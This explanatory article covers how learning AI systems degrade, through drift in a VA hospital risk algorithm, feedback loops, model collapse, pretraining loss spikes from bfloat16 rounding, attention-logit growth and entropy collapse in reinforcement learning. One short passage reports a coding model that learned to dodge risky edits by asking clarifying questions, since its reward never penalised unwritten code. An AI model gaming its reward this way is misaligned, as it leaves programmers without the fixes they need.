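# How learning AI systems degrade: training instability, drift, feedback loops and model collapse

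## What it means for a learning system to degrade

Machine-learning systems are programs that learn their behavior from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Examples include the large language models behind chatbots and the scoring tools that banks and hospitals have used for decades. Such a system degrades when it does its job worse than it used to, or worse than the version it replaced. This can happen during training, when a company replaces one version with the next, or years after anyone last changed the model. The causes often have little in common and need different repairs, but users usually notice only that the system got worse.

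A useful running example is Care Assessment Needs (CAN), an algorithm the US Veterans Health Administration (VA) uses to estimate how likely each of more than five million veterans is to enter hospital or die within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) tracked CAN's performance on records from 2016 to 2021. CAN is a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of learned model. It multiplies each fact about a patient (age band, recent admissions, blood results) by a number called a weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability. A large language model has billions of weights, arranged in layers, but it learns them in a broadly similar way.

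### How training works

During training, the model takes an example, such as one veteran's record from 2016, and outputs a probability that hospitalization or death follows. The training program compares this prediction with what happened and computes a loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. A common choice is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. If the veteran was hospitalized, the loss is 0.69 if the model had predicted a probability of 0.5, and 3.2 if it had predicted 0.04.

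Next, the program works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. It then shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss for that weight

The learning rate sets the size of the step. Training a neural network repeats this loop a huge number of times, each time on a small batch of examples. Statistical software usually fits a small model like CAN with a faster, related rule.

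For a language model, the example is a stretch of text, and the prediction is a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss is again −ln(p), averaged over the tokens, so it is lower when the model assigns higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, in a stage called pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips.

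Further training then makes the pretrained model useful, often through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, each answer gets a score called a reward, and updates make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward may come from human preferences or from an automatic check of a math answer or a program. Because the model generates the examples it learns from, a bad update also worsens the examples for the next one, whereas pretraining text is chosen beforehand and is not changed by updates.

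In deployment, the finished model runs inside a product. The same report distinguishes a model such as GPT-5 from a system such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. The software around a model is called its harness. It includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the user normally never sees), memory handling, tools and default settings.

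### Frozen, retrained and continuously learning systems

Some systems keep the same weights indefinitely after release, and medical regulators call these locked. *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a 2019 discussion paper from the US Food and Drug Administration, defines a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result each time for the same input and does not change with use. As late as December 2024, Healthcare Dive described the AI devices then on the US market as locked. The version of CAN that Kolla and colleagues studied also fits this definition. Its developers trained it on 2016 records, the VA put it into service in January 2019, and the researchers scored every year's patients with the original weights.

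A chatbot meets only half of that definition. Its weights do not change with use, but the software normally picks each token partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer one day and a poor one the next even though nothing has changed.

Other systems get new weights at intervals, when the developer trains a new version on fresher data, tests it and swaps it in. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* compared a frozen model with regularly retrained ones at predicting which emergency patients will need a bed. It scored them by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who was admitted above a random one who was not (0.5 is random guessing, 1 is perfect). Over a simulated run from 2018 to 2023, the frozen model averaged 0.875. Retraining every six months improved this somewhat, to 0.893, and retraining every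 quarter did no better, at 0.892.

The third kind updates continuously. In its purest form, every new case slightly adjusts the weights as it arrives. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, runs something close to this. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle that collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with Cursor's coding model, turns the users' reactions into rewards, computes new weights, tests them and releases the result, as often as every five hours. This is still interval retraining, since each checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) stays fixed while it serves users, but the short interval leaves less time for checking between versions. In the EU, Article 15 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to limit the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs.

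The weights of today's chatbots are frozen while people talk to them, though their makers replace the models from time to time. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the normal situation as "trained once, frozen and deployed". Producing a reply uses only the first step of training. The computer runs the text through the weights to get a token, adds that token to the text, and repeats. It doesn't compute a loss or change the weights, so an ordinary conversation only lengthens the prompt. If a user corrects a mistake and the chatbot then gets it right, the correction is in that conversation's prompt, and a new conversation starts without it.

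Memory features work around this by saving notes and feeding them into later prompts, which can change behavior substantially. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave a customer-service agent an external memory and ran it four times through 97 simulated banking tasks. When the memory could store lessons from the verified solution to each failed task, the success rate rose to 2.6 times that of the same model without memory, with no change to the weights. The figure somewhat overstates the benefit because the agent was repeating the same tasks. Notes also have limits. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared prompt-based methods with several that change weights, and reinforcement learning on the job handled outdated facts best, though noisy rewards impaired it.

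Conversations can still affect the weights, though more slowly, if the developer uses them to train a later version, as Cursor does. Researchers are also testing ways to let a released model keep learning. *In-Cell Learning (2026)* trains new facts into the small rounding gaps that compression leaves around each stored weight. Fan and colleagues gave language models tools to edit their own weights directly. A model with 27 billion parameters made itself 6.6 percentage points more accurate on math problems it had not seen. A 9-billion-parameter model from the same family submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Both needed write access to the weights, which an ordinary chat does not provide.

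### Why training failures matter to users

Problems during training can affect users even when the weights in service are frozen, because every replacement comes out of another training run and users compare the new version with the one they had. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that an updated version may be worse "in unexpected ways", so they test each one before release.

A good earlier version of a learning system is only weak evidence that later versions will be good too. In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) deliberately disturbed training runs. On a simulated running task, one brief jump in the learning rate permanently wrecked training with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, while two other algorithms carried on. All three had comparable scores before the jump, so nobody could have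 predicted from the scores which run would break.

Developers can spot a failure like that and go back to an earlier checkpoint. Damage that ordinary tests miss is more likely to reach the public. Cursor's model, for instance, learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward never penalized it for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell, making the model a worse assistant for programmers who needed a fix, until the company noticed and changed the reward.

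### Where degradation enters

Degradation can start in the world the system operates in, the software around the model, the data for the next round of training, or the model's weights. If a VA care coordinator working through the list of high-risk veterans complains that too many of them turn out to be fine, any of these four could be the cause.

With CAN, the world did change. The share of patients who entered hospital or died within 90 days fell from 3.8% of those scored in 2016 to 3.0% of those scored in 2020. Among veterans at or above the 90th percentile of risk, it fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, a change Kolla and colleagues put at 18,288 extra false positives. The lower overall rate explains much of this increase. CAN scores are percentile ranks, so the list always holds about a tenth of all patients, and it has to contain more false alarms when fewer patients have bad outcomes. By the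 study's counts, the list caught about 48% of the bad outcomes in both years, so at this cutoff the model was picking out patients about as well as before. The coordinator would still be right that the list got worse. This kind of change is called drift.

Suppose instead that the patients had stayed the same, but a software update changed how the system fills in missing blood results. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* reports a real fault of this type in a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. The code filled in missing values one way in training and another way in use. On one outside dataset, this mismatch lowered AUROC by 0.13, seven times what retraining gained in the emergency-bed simulation, and it raised no error message. Changes to thresholds, data interfaces and software dependencies can also cause degradation, as *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability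 of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* points out. The people around the system can matter too. *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI in service, found degradation associated with hospital workflow where the patient population had barely shifted. For a chatbot, the equivalent faults are in the harness, such as a new system prompt or a lower default setting.

Retraining the model on new VA records can create a feedback loop. Suppose nurses gave extra care to the veterans that CAN flagged, and the care kept some of them out of hospital. The new records then show people with alarming histories and no bad outcome. A model trained on those records will score similar people as low risk and flag healthier veterans instead. If a language model also drafted the clinical notes, its text enters the next training set as synthetic data, and several rounds of retraining this way can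 lead to model collapse.

Finally, the weights can deteriorate even when the data and software are sound. Suppose the VA replaced CAN with a neural network and kept training it on each new year of patients. The loss might jump suddenly (a loss spike) and never recover (divergence). Less visibly, the network might lose what it had learned about rare conditions (catastrophic forgetting) or become steadily worse at learning anything new (loss of plasticity). In each case, the hospital coordinator would again get a list with the wrong people on it. A chatbot can also collapse during reinforcement learning.

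Retraining on recent data is a suitable remedy for only some of these cases. It can help when conditions have changed since the model was trained, but it does not fix a broken data feed, and it completes the feedback loop when the model's own outputs have shaped the new data. *High Time for Pathology AI* treats retraining as an option once the root cause is known, and describes degradation over time as a risk that may not materialize.

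### Model collapse, mode collapse and overfitting

People often confuse model collapse with two similar problems. Suppose a developer trains a program on a large set of real handwritten digits so that it can draw its own.

An overfitted program has learned its training examples too closely. It can still draw all ten digits, and it may redraw the training images down to the smudges, but its loss on new handwriting rises while its loss on the training images keeps falling.

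Mode collapse is a lack of variety in a single generator's output, which clusters around a few modes, or peaks, of the data distribution. For example, a generator trained on images of digits might draw convincing ones and sevens but hardly anything else, even though its training set held plenty of every digit. Researchers first described the problem in generative adversarial networks, where one network makes images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. The first network can settle on a handful of images that reliably fool the second. Language models can show something similar after fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, repeating a few safe phrasings. Mode collapse can be distinguished from overfitting by measuring how close the output is to the training data and to new data. An overfitted generator's output is close to the training data but far from new data, while a mode-collapsed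 generator's output is far from both.

Model collapse occurs across a succession of models, each trained on the output of the one before. For example, the first model is trained on real handwriting and draws slightly too few odd-looking sevens. The second is trained on those drawings, so it has fewer odd sevens to learn from, and the third is trained on the second's drawings. The rare cases, the tail of the distribution, usually vanish first, and later generations can lose much more. The last model may also draw too narrow a range of digits, so its output can look just like mode collapse. Telling the two apart requires knowing where the training data came from. A chatbot that grows repetitive after reinforcement learning may never have been trained on another model's text, so repetitiveness alone is not evidence of model collapse.

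## Loss spikes and divergence in pretraining

In a healthy pretraining run, the loss falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly, but in some runs it suddenly jumps. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes the training of six open language models, the largest of which has 375 billion weights. Late in the first phase of that model's training, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. A loss of 0.9 corresponds to a typical probability of 41% for the correct next token, and a loss of 18 to about one in 66 million.

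### Brief spikes and slow divergence

Most loss spikes last a few steps, after which the loss returns to its old path. Divergence is rarer and wastes more computing power. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, studied a delayed form of divergence that they call a time-bomb spike, using models with 28 million to 1.4 billion weights. They trained 404-million-weight models on 96 billion tokens each, about 12 times the amount that makes the best use of computing power at that size. Two of these models had nearly the same loss for most of training. Then the one with the higher learning rate stopped improving, and its loss rose steadily until the end. The run had already used most of its computing budget when the rise began, and its loss curve had looked normal until then.

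### How the output logits drift

Chen and colleagues traced the slow failures to the model's last layer, which produces the logits. This layer holds one row of weights for every token in the vocabulary. The earlier layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The last layer multiplies each row by the hidden state, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get that token's logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities:

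pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_V)]

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The loss, also called cross-entropy, is −ln(p) for the correct token. Its slope with respect to each logit is simple: pᵢ − 1 for the correct token and pᵢ for every other token.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, the model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second is correct. The slopes of the loss with respect to the tokens' logits are 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1. These slopes always add up to zero because the probabilities add up to 1 and exactly one token is correct. To get the slope for a single weight, the training program multiplies the token's slope by the hidden-state entry that the weight acts on, so the slopes across the vocabulary still cancel. Plain gradient descent subtracts the same multiple of every slope, so the changes to the weights also cancel across the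 vocabulary and the average row doesn't change.

Language models usually train with Adam, or a close variant called AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. For every weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the slope g and another, v, of the squared slope:

m = β₁ × old m + (1 − β₁) × g

v = β₂ × old v + (1 − β₂) × g²

Adam then changes the weight by the learning rate times m/√v, apart from small corrections. Dividing by √v gives larger relative steps to weights whose slopes are usually small, such as those of rare tokens, which helps the model learn those tokens. But it also stops the changes to different weights from cancelling. On the first step of training, m/√v is +1 or −1 for every weight, whatever the size of the slope. With a hidden-state entry of 1, the slopes 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1 become 1, −1 and 1. Adam lowers two of the weights and raises one by the same amount,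 so their average falls by a third of the learning rate.

Later steps are less uneven, but v still differs greatly between common and rare tokens. Over thousands of steps, the average row can drift far, and the average logit drifts with it. Felix and Tobias Stollenwerk described this effect in 2025.

In exact arithmetic, the drift would be harmless. Adding the same number c to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax formula by exp(c), and the factor cancels. Logits of 0 and 1 give probabilities of 27% and 73%, and so do logits of 300 and 301. The gradients that train the rest of the network don't change either.

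### Why the drift matters in 16-bit arithmetic

Much of modern training uses inexact arithmetic in a 16-bit format called bfloat16. The format uses one bit for a number's sign, eight for its scale and seven for its digits. Between 2ᵉ and 2ᵉ⁺¹, neighboring bfloat16 numbers are 2ᵉ⁻⁷ apart. This gap is about 0.008 for numbers between 1 and 2, and grows to 2 for numbers between 256 and 512.

Bfloat16 therefore cannot represent logits of both 300 and 301. The value 301 lies halfway between 300 and 302, and the usual rounding rule changes it to 300. The two tokens now have equal logits, so their probabilities change from 27% and 73% to 50% each. If the second token was correct, its loss rises from 0.31 to 0.69. Softmax software normally subtracts the largest logit first, but this cannot restore a difference that rounding has already removed.

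To test whether rounding causes the divergence, Chen and colleagues trained models with 28 million weights on 16 billion tokens and changed only the precision of the output layer. One version used 32-bit numbers throughout that layer. The "mixed" version, the standard arrangement, stored the weights in 32 bits and rounded them to bfloat16 for the calculation. A third version used bfloat16 both for the calculation and for storing the layer's weights and optimizer state. The table gives how many of five runs diverged at each peak learning rate.

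| Output layer | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | – | – | – | – | 0 of 5 |
| Mixed | – | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| All bfloat16 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The logits grew in the 32-bit runs too, but those runs stayed stable. This is good evidence that large logits destabilize training through rounding, at least in these models. It is less clear whether the same thing happens in big commercial runs. A learning rate of 0.1 is about 700 times the peak rate that the K2 Team used for its 375-billion-weight model. Small models tolerate higher rates, but Chen and colleagues chose these rates to provoke failures, and they acknowledge that the results may not fully carry over to larger models at normal settings.

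### Keeping the output logits in range

The best-known remedy comes from PaLM, a language model that Google trained in 2022. Its developers noticed the growing logits and added a penalty called z-loss:

total loss = cross-entropy + λ × (ln Z)²

Here Z is the denominator of the softmax, and λ is a small number, typically 0.0001. Adding c to every logit doesn't change the cross-entropy but adds c to ln Z, so the penalty pushes the logits toward zero. For a two-token vocabulary with logits of 0 and 1, the penalty is about 0.0002. With logits of 300 and 301, it is about 9, which would be much larger than the rest of the loss.

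Mean-centering, or μ-centering, removes the drift directly by subtracting the average row from every row after each update. Chen and colleagues propose a third option, using SGD with momentum instead of AdamW in the output layer only. SGD with momentum also averages recent slopes, but it doesn't rescale each weight separately, so the slopes still cancel.

All three remedies prevented divergence in all five mixed-precision runs at a learning rate of 0.1 and kept the rounding error small. They differed more in tests on 404-million-weight models, in a setup prone to brief spikes. At a learning rate of 0.1, z-loss gave the lowest final loss, 3.16, followed by centering at 3.17, SGD at 3.19 and plain AdamW at 3.30. At 0.3, SGD still reached 3.17, while the other three runs spiked and never recovered. SGD therefore tolerates a wider range of learning rates, but with an output layer entirely in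 bfloat16, it learned more slowly and finished with a noticeably higher loss than the other two remedies.

Computing the output layer in 32 bits also works, but it uses a lot of compute because the layer is one of the largest calculations in the model. Z-loss adds very little computation and is still used. Chen and colleagues report that the Marin project's 2026 recipe for open models includes it, and that results got substantially worse in tests without it.

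### Why skipping bad batches doesn't cure brief spikes

The text in the training batches was at most part of the cause of PaLM's loss spikes. PaLM's developers got past each spike by going back to an earlier checkpoint and skipping the batches around the spike. But when they trained the model on those same batches from a different checkpoint, the spikes did not return.

Chen and colleagues investigated this in a 162-million-parameter model with brief loss spikes. They skipped any batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from the recent average and restored the optimizer to its earlier state, but new spikes soon followed. The researchers did not run this test on the slow kind of failure.

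The worst single prediction found shows that the text had little to do with the loss spikes. A passage about a war commemoration broke off at "The Command", and the next token should have been "ery", completing "Commandery". The model instead gave the unrelated token "ible" a logit of 782, and the loss on that prediction was 610. Replacing "Command" with a comma cut the loss to 12.7, although "ery" makes no sense after a comma. Ignoring the worst 0.2% of tokens removed the visible spikes, but the model then learned less well.

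Changing the network itself worked better. A language model rescales its internal numbers to a standard size between layers, a step called normalization. Many current models then multiply each number by a learned factor, or gain. In five pairs of otherwise matched runs, adding these gains greatly reduced the brief spikes, but the slow failures still occurred in models with gains.

*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on Ling, a language model with about 300 billion weights, describes a version of skipping that reuses the data instead of discarding it. When a spike occurs, the training program cancels the update and randomly mixes the same data into later batches. If the spike continues, the program lowers the learning rate for that step. The developers found this effective but still had difficulty eliminating spikes completely.

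### The K2-Horizon training record

Developers rarely publish what went wrong in a large run, so the K2 Team's logs are valuable. The team trained its 375-billion-weight model on 15.1 trillion tokens in 450,000 steps. The run had two phases with different data mixes, the first of 210,000 steps and the second of 240,000. To find spikes, the team compared the loss at each step with its recent history:

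spike score = (loss − running median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The running median covers a window of recent steps equal to 1% of the run. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of the losses in that window from the running median, and the factor of 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. Medians are useful because a few extreme losses hardly move them. A score above 5 counts as a spike, and the spike ends once the score has stayed below 2 for three steps in a row. In one example, the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, which gave a score of about 15. At that point in the run, any loss above roughly 0.95 would have counted as a spike.

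When a run goes back to a checkpoint, training repeats the steps after it, and the original steps become a discarded branch. In phase 1, the team counted 83 spike episodes on the accepted run (the steps that led to the final model) and 184 on discarded branches. In phase 2, it counted 71 and 38. The 184 includes repeats, because a spike that came back in a new attempt was counted again. Half of the accepted episodes in phase 1 lasted four steps or fewer, but some spikes were far worse. In one on a discarded branch, the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The team went back 2,546 steps, and the second attempt passed the same point smoothly.

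A monitoring program handled the routine cases. Every half hour it checked for ten consecutive steps whose losses were all above 0.97, with at least one above 1.2. Requiring both conditions meant that the program ignored single bad steps as well as mild rises. If it found such a stretch, it restarted the run from the last checkpoint before the trouble. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on the team's previous model, gives the rule:

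restart step = checkpoint interval × (spike step ÷ checkpoint interval, rounded down)

The K2-Horizon run saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, so a spike at step 199,555 means restarting from step 199,500. Engineers could go back further if that didn't help. The team counts a restart as a rollback only if it rewinds more than 250 steps. Of the 40 rollbacks, 29 were in phase 1 and 35 followed a spike. The longest went back 4,217 steps, discarding training on about 141 billion tokens.

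The jump to 18 happened near step 199,555. The engineers restarted the run ten times from step 199,500. Six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within the next few steps. The engineers then went back to step 196,000, and the run got past the point where it had been spiking, but more spikes followed a few hundred steps later. They restarted from step 200,500 more than 40 times before going back to step 200,000, which got the run past these spikes.

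A longer run-up solved the problem, which fits what PaLM's developers saw and suggests that the exact state of the weights and the optimizer matters as well as the data. The team deliberately set no limit on how many times the monitor can restart from the same checkpoint, so that repeated failures would alert an engineer.

*K2-Horizon* reports that the gradient norm, a single number for the overall size of the slopes across all weights, gave almost no advance warning of loss spikes. When it was one standard deviation higher than usual over the last ten steps, the odds of a spike starting rose by a factor of 1.9 in phase 1 and 1.8 in phase 2. Readings from 11 to 100 steps earlier did not measurably improve prediction. Even this late rise in the gradient norm may have been the start of the spike itself.

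The team's six models don't show a simple link between size and stability. The 7-billion-weight model needed 43 rollbacks, while a 36-billion-weight model needed five. The team credits a modified form of normalization with making training more stable, but the 7-billion-weight model had it too. The learning rate may explain more. In *K2-V2*, where the rate fell over the run, the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40% of training. Most of the K2-Horizon runs held the rate at its peak, and in those runs the share was between 43% and 67%. It was 91% for the smallest model, the only one trained with a falling rate. The team suspects that the long stretch at the peak rate is responsible for the later spikes, but it did not test this by training the same model both ways.

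### Growing logits inside attention layers

Logits can also grow too large deeper inside a language model, in the attention layers that let each token draw on the tokens before it. Each token produces a list of numbers called a query, and each earlier token produces another list called a key. The layer multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds the products and divides by √d, where d is the length of each list, to get an attention logit. A softmax then turns these logits into weights that determine how much the token takes from each earlier one.

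If the numbers in the queries and keys double, the attention logits quadruple. Two earlier tokens with logits of 1 and 2 get 27% and 73% of the attention, but with logits of 4 and 8 they get 2% and 98%. *IMU-1* (2026), a report on training small language models, describes how this growth saturates the softmax, so that nearly all the attention goes to very few tokens. The usual remedy is query-key normalization, or QK-norm:

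attention logit = γ × (query / RMS of query) · (key / RMS of key)

RMS, the root mean square, measures the typical size of the numbers in a list, and γ is a learned gain. The logit can't exceed γ × d, however large the original queries and keys become.

The benefit is clearest in tests that compare models with and without normalization. In *QUEST* (2026), which mostly studied image models, one model with standard attention crashed after about 20,000 steps, while the normalized versions kept training. Normalizing only one of the two lists was enough to prevent the crash.

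QK-norm doesn't fully prevent instability, because its learned gain γ can grow. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) describes a model that makes predictions from tables of data. At first, the model's attention scales grew during training, and sudden jumps in the loss followed. QK-norm with learned gains steadied the loss, but the gains kept growing and the gradient norm eventually rose, so the developers removed the gains.

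The choice of which numbers to normalize together also matters. An attention layer contains many heads, smaller attention units that work in parallel. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose attention logits kept growing even with QK-norm. The model normalized all the heads in a layer together and was trained with Muon, an optimizer that updates whole blocks of weights at once. A few heads could then become very large while the layer's overall size stayed the same. Normalizing each head separately stopped the growth.

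Another remedy, QK-Clip, scales down the query and key weights whenever the largest attention logit passes a set limit. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) compared QK-Clip with QK-norm on a 400-million-weight model and found that QK-norm kept the logits lower and produced fewer large jumps in the gradient norm. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) proposes limiting the learning rates of the query and key weights instead. Training was about as stable as with QK-norm and about 10% faster, but the tests lasted only 5,000 steps, too short to catch failures that develop slowly.

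Chen and colleagues used QK-norm in all their models, and some still diverged. Controlling the attention logits does not protect the output layer, so a long run may need a separate remedy for each.

### Other explanations of spikes

*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that doesn't involve rounding. It starts from a limit on step size, which *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) sets out. Near a minimum with curvature λ, plain gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by (1 − ηλ) at each step. If ηλ is 0.5, the distance halves. If it is 2.5, each step overshoots and lands one and a half times as far away on the other side. The limit for stable training is ηλ = 2.

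With Adam, the effective step size is η/√v, where η is the learning rate and v is a slow-moving average of the squared gradients. As the model learns, its gradients shrink, so v falls and the steps get larger. The steps can eventually cross the stability limit, and the gradients start to grow again. Because v responds slowly, it keeps falling for a while and the steps keep getting larger. Bai and colleagues observed this in a model with a single weight. Training crossed the limit at step 782, but v kept falling until step 845. Then v rose, the steps became shorter and the loss recovered.

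β₂ controls how slowly v reacts. In a 187-million-weight language model trained on 100 billion tokens, lowering β₂ from its default of 0.999 made spikes less frequent. Spikes can still occur at lower values. K2-Horizon used 0.95, and its largest run had 376 spike episodes, counting discarded branches.

This account and the rounding account probably describe different events. A slow v explains a spike that ends by itself, because v eventually catches up, but it doesn't explain why the 28-million-weight models diverged with a bfloat16 output layer and trained normally with a 32-bit one. Rounding errors can also arise outside the output layer. Chen and colleagues cite other recent work in which bfloat16 errors in the attention calculation caused delayed instability. Small numerical differences also cause a separate problem in reinforcement learning.

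According to an older theory, spikes occur because the loss surface gets steeper as the loss falls, until the usual step is too large. Bai and colleagues showed that Adam can produce spikes even when the curvature never changes, so steepening isn't necessary, though they accept that both effects probably contribute in large models. Depth also seems to matter. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025), a study of chemistry models, found no spikes in networks with fewer than ten layers, and spikes appeared more likely as networks got deeper. Runs that spiked did not recover on their own. A much lower learning rate prevented the spikes but left the model with a higher final loss, which helps explain why developers accept some instability.

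### Whether recovered spikes leave lasting damage

Short spikes that recover seem to do little harm. In the most direct check, *BioMatrix* (Pei, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) further trained two existing language models, with 1.7 and 4 billion weights, on biological data. Both training runs had several spikes that recovered without intervention. Loss on held-out data was essentially the same at the checkpoints before and after each prominent spike, and then kept improving. An average loss could still hide damage to a particular skill, and the study had no matching run without spikes.

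Longer spikes are more dangerous. *Every FLOP Counts* reports that narrow spikes, lasting only a few steps, had minimal effect, while wide ones sometimes pushed benchmark scores close to random guessing. The K2 Team had seen wide spikes hurt performance on later tasks, so in *K2-V2* it rolled training back only for those and continued through narrow ones. The accepted run of K2-Horizon's largest model contains 154 spike episodes, yet the model is competitive with other strong open models of its size. This makes serious lasting damage from most short spikes unlikely, although nobody knows how good the model would have been without them.

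A model can get much worse without a spike in its training loss. During a later stage of training, the 3.7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model lost about 28 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and 15 on a set of school math problems, but its loss didn't spike. Both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint the team tested.

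## Collapse during reinforcement learning

A language model that was stable during pretraining can still fail during reinforcement learning, sometimes within a few dozen updates. In entropy collapse, the model starts repeating a few answers and stops exploring others. In entropy explosion, its outputs become increasingly random while its scores fall.

### Learning from answers a program can check

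When a program checks the model's answers, researchers speak of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. (Rewards taken from user approval have problems of their own.)

In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used algorithm, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem. The checking program gives each answer a reward, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

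advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the correct answers and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones, in proportion to the advantage. If all eight answers are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

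Researchers call the model in training the policy, since it is a rule for choosing the next token. Entropy measures how spread out its choices are:

H = −[p₁ ln(p₁) + p₂ ln(p₂) + …]

A policy that gives two options a probability of 50% each has an entropy of 0.69. At 99% and 1%, the entropy is 0.056, about a twelfth as much. The difference matters because the policy learns only from the answers it generates. At 99% and 1%, a group of eight answers has less than an 8% chance of including the rarer option. If that option is the better one, training will rarely reinforce it.

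### Entropy collapse

The effect of an update on entropy depends on which token it reinforces. YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, estimate the change caused by one sampled token s as:

ΔH ≈ −η × ρ × A × [pₛ ln(pₛ) − Σ pⱼ² ln(pⱼ) + H × (pₛ − Σ pⱼ²)]

Here η is the learning rate, A is the advantage, and the sums run over the whole vocabulary. The importance ratio ρ equals 1 for freshly written answers. For a policy with two tokens at 90% and 10%, the bracket is 0.04 for the common token and −0.36 for the rare one. Rewarding the common token lowers entropy a little, while rewarding the rare one raises it by nine times as much. But the common token comes up nine times as often, so if both tokens earn the same reward, the effects cancel on average.

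They stop canceling, and entropy falls, when the policy's most probable tokens also earn the higher rewards. This is likely when pretraining has already made the model fairly good at the task. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in models with 8 and 32 billion weights, on competition math and on AppWorld, a set of tasks for agents that use software tools. GRPO lost nearly 90% of its entropy over training. RLOO, a simpler algorithm that uses each batch of answers for a single update, lost considerably less.

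Scores on the training task can hide this loss. A narrowed policy may get more problems right on the first try but solve fewer when allowed many tries. Petrenko and colleagues trained a model on math with GRPO and then on AppWorld, where it did poorly because it no longer explored. Models that had kept their entropy learned the second task better.

The narrowing can also be fast. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30.

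Random sampling tends to lower entropy even when every answer gets the same reward. Suppose a small batch moves a 50/50 policy to either 60/40 or 40/60, with equal chances. The average probability of each option is still 50%, but entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.67 nats in either case. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proves that such noise lowers entropy on average if entropy is concave along each update. The result also covers training in which every answer gets a reward of −1. This training usually raises entropy, but the theory predicts rare, large drops, and an experiment showed them.

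A fall in entropy isn't necessarily harmful. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that the policy may be dropping errors or redundant wording, as well as valuable ways of solving a problem. In its comparison, a method called Clip-Cov finished with one of the lowest entropies and one of the highest accuracies. Petrenko and colleagues found that runs with more entropy throughout training tended to score higher, but the link was weaker on math than on AppWorld. They suspect that their models' math abilities were already heavily optimized, leaving less to discover. Success over many tries and performance on unfamiliar tasks are better guides to whether a fall in entropy has done harm.

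### A rounding error that looks like entropy collapse

GRPO usually makes several updates from the same batch of answers. After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that wrote them, so the training program tracks how far each token's probability has moved:

update ratio = new probability / old probability

Clipping stops an update from pushing a token's probability further once the ratio of its new probability to its old one leaves a set range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raises the upper limit to 1.28, which lets the probabilities of rare tokens increase more and so helps preserve entropy.

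Petrenko and colleagues found that common training software undermines these limits by rounding the logarithms of the probabilities to bfloat16 before calculating the ratio. This is the same coarse format that distorted large logits in pretraining. For a token with a probability of about 1%, neighboring bfloat16 values of the logarithm are 0.03 apart. Rounding up and rounding down are equally likely, but converting the logarithms back into a ratio makes upward errors larger than downward ones. An error of +0.03 raises the ratio by 3.05%, while an error of −0.03 lowers it by 2.96%.

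The average ratio is therefore slightly too high, so tokens whose probability is rising hit the upper limit too early, and tokens whose probability is falling hit the lower limit too late. The bias on each token is tiny, but it always pushes toward lower entropy.

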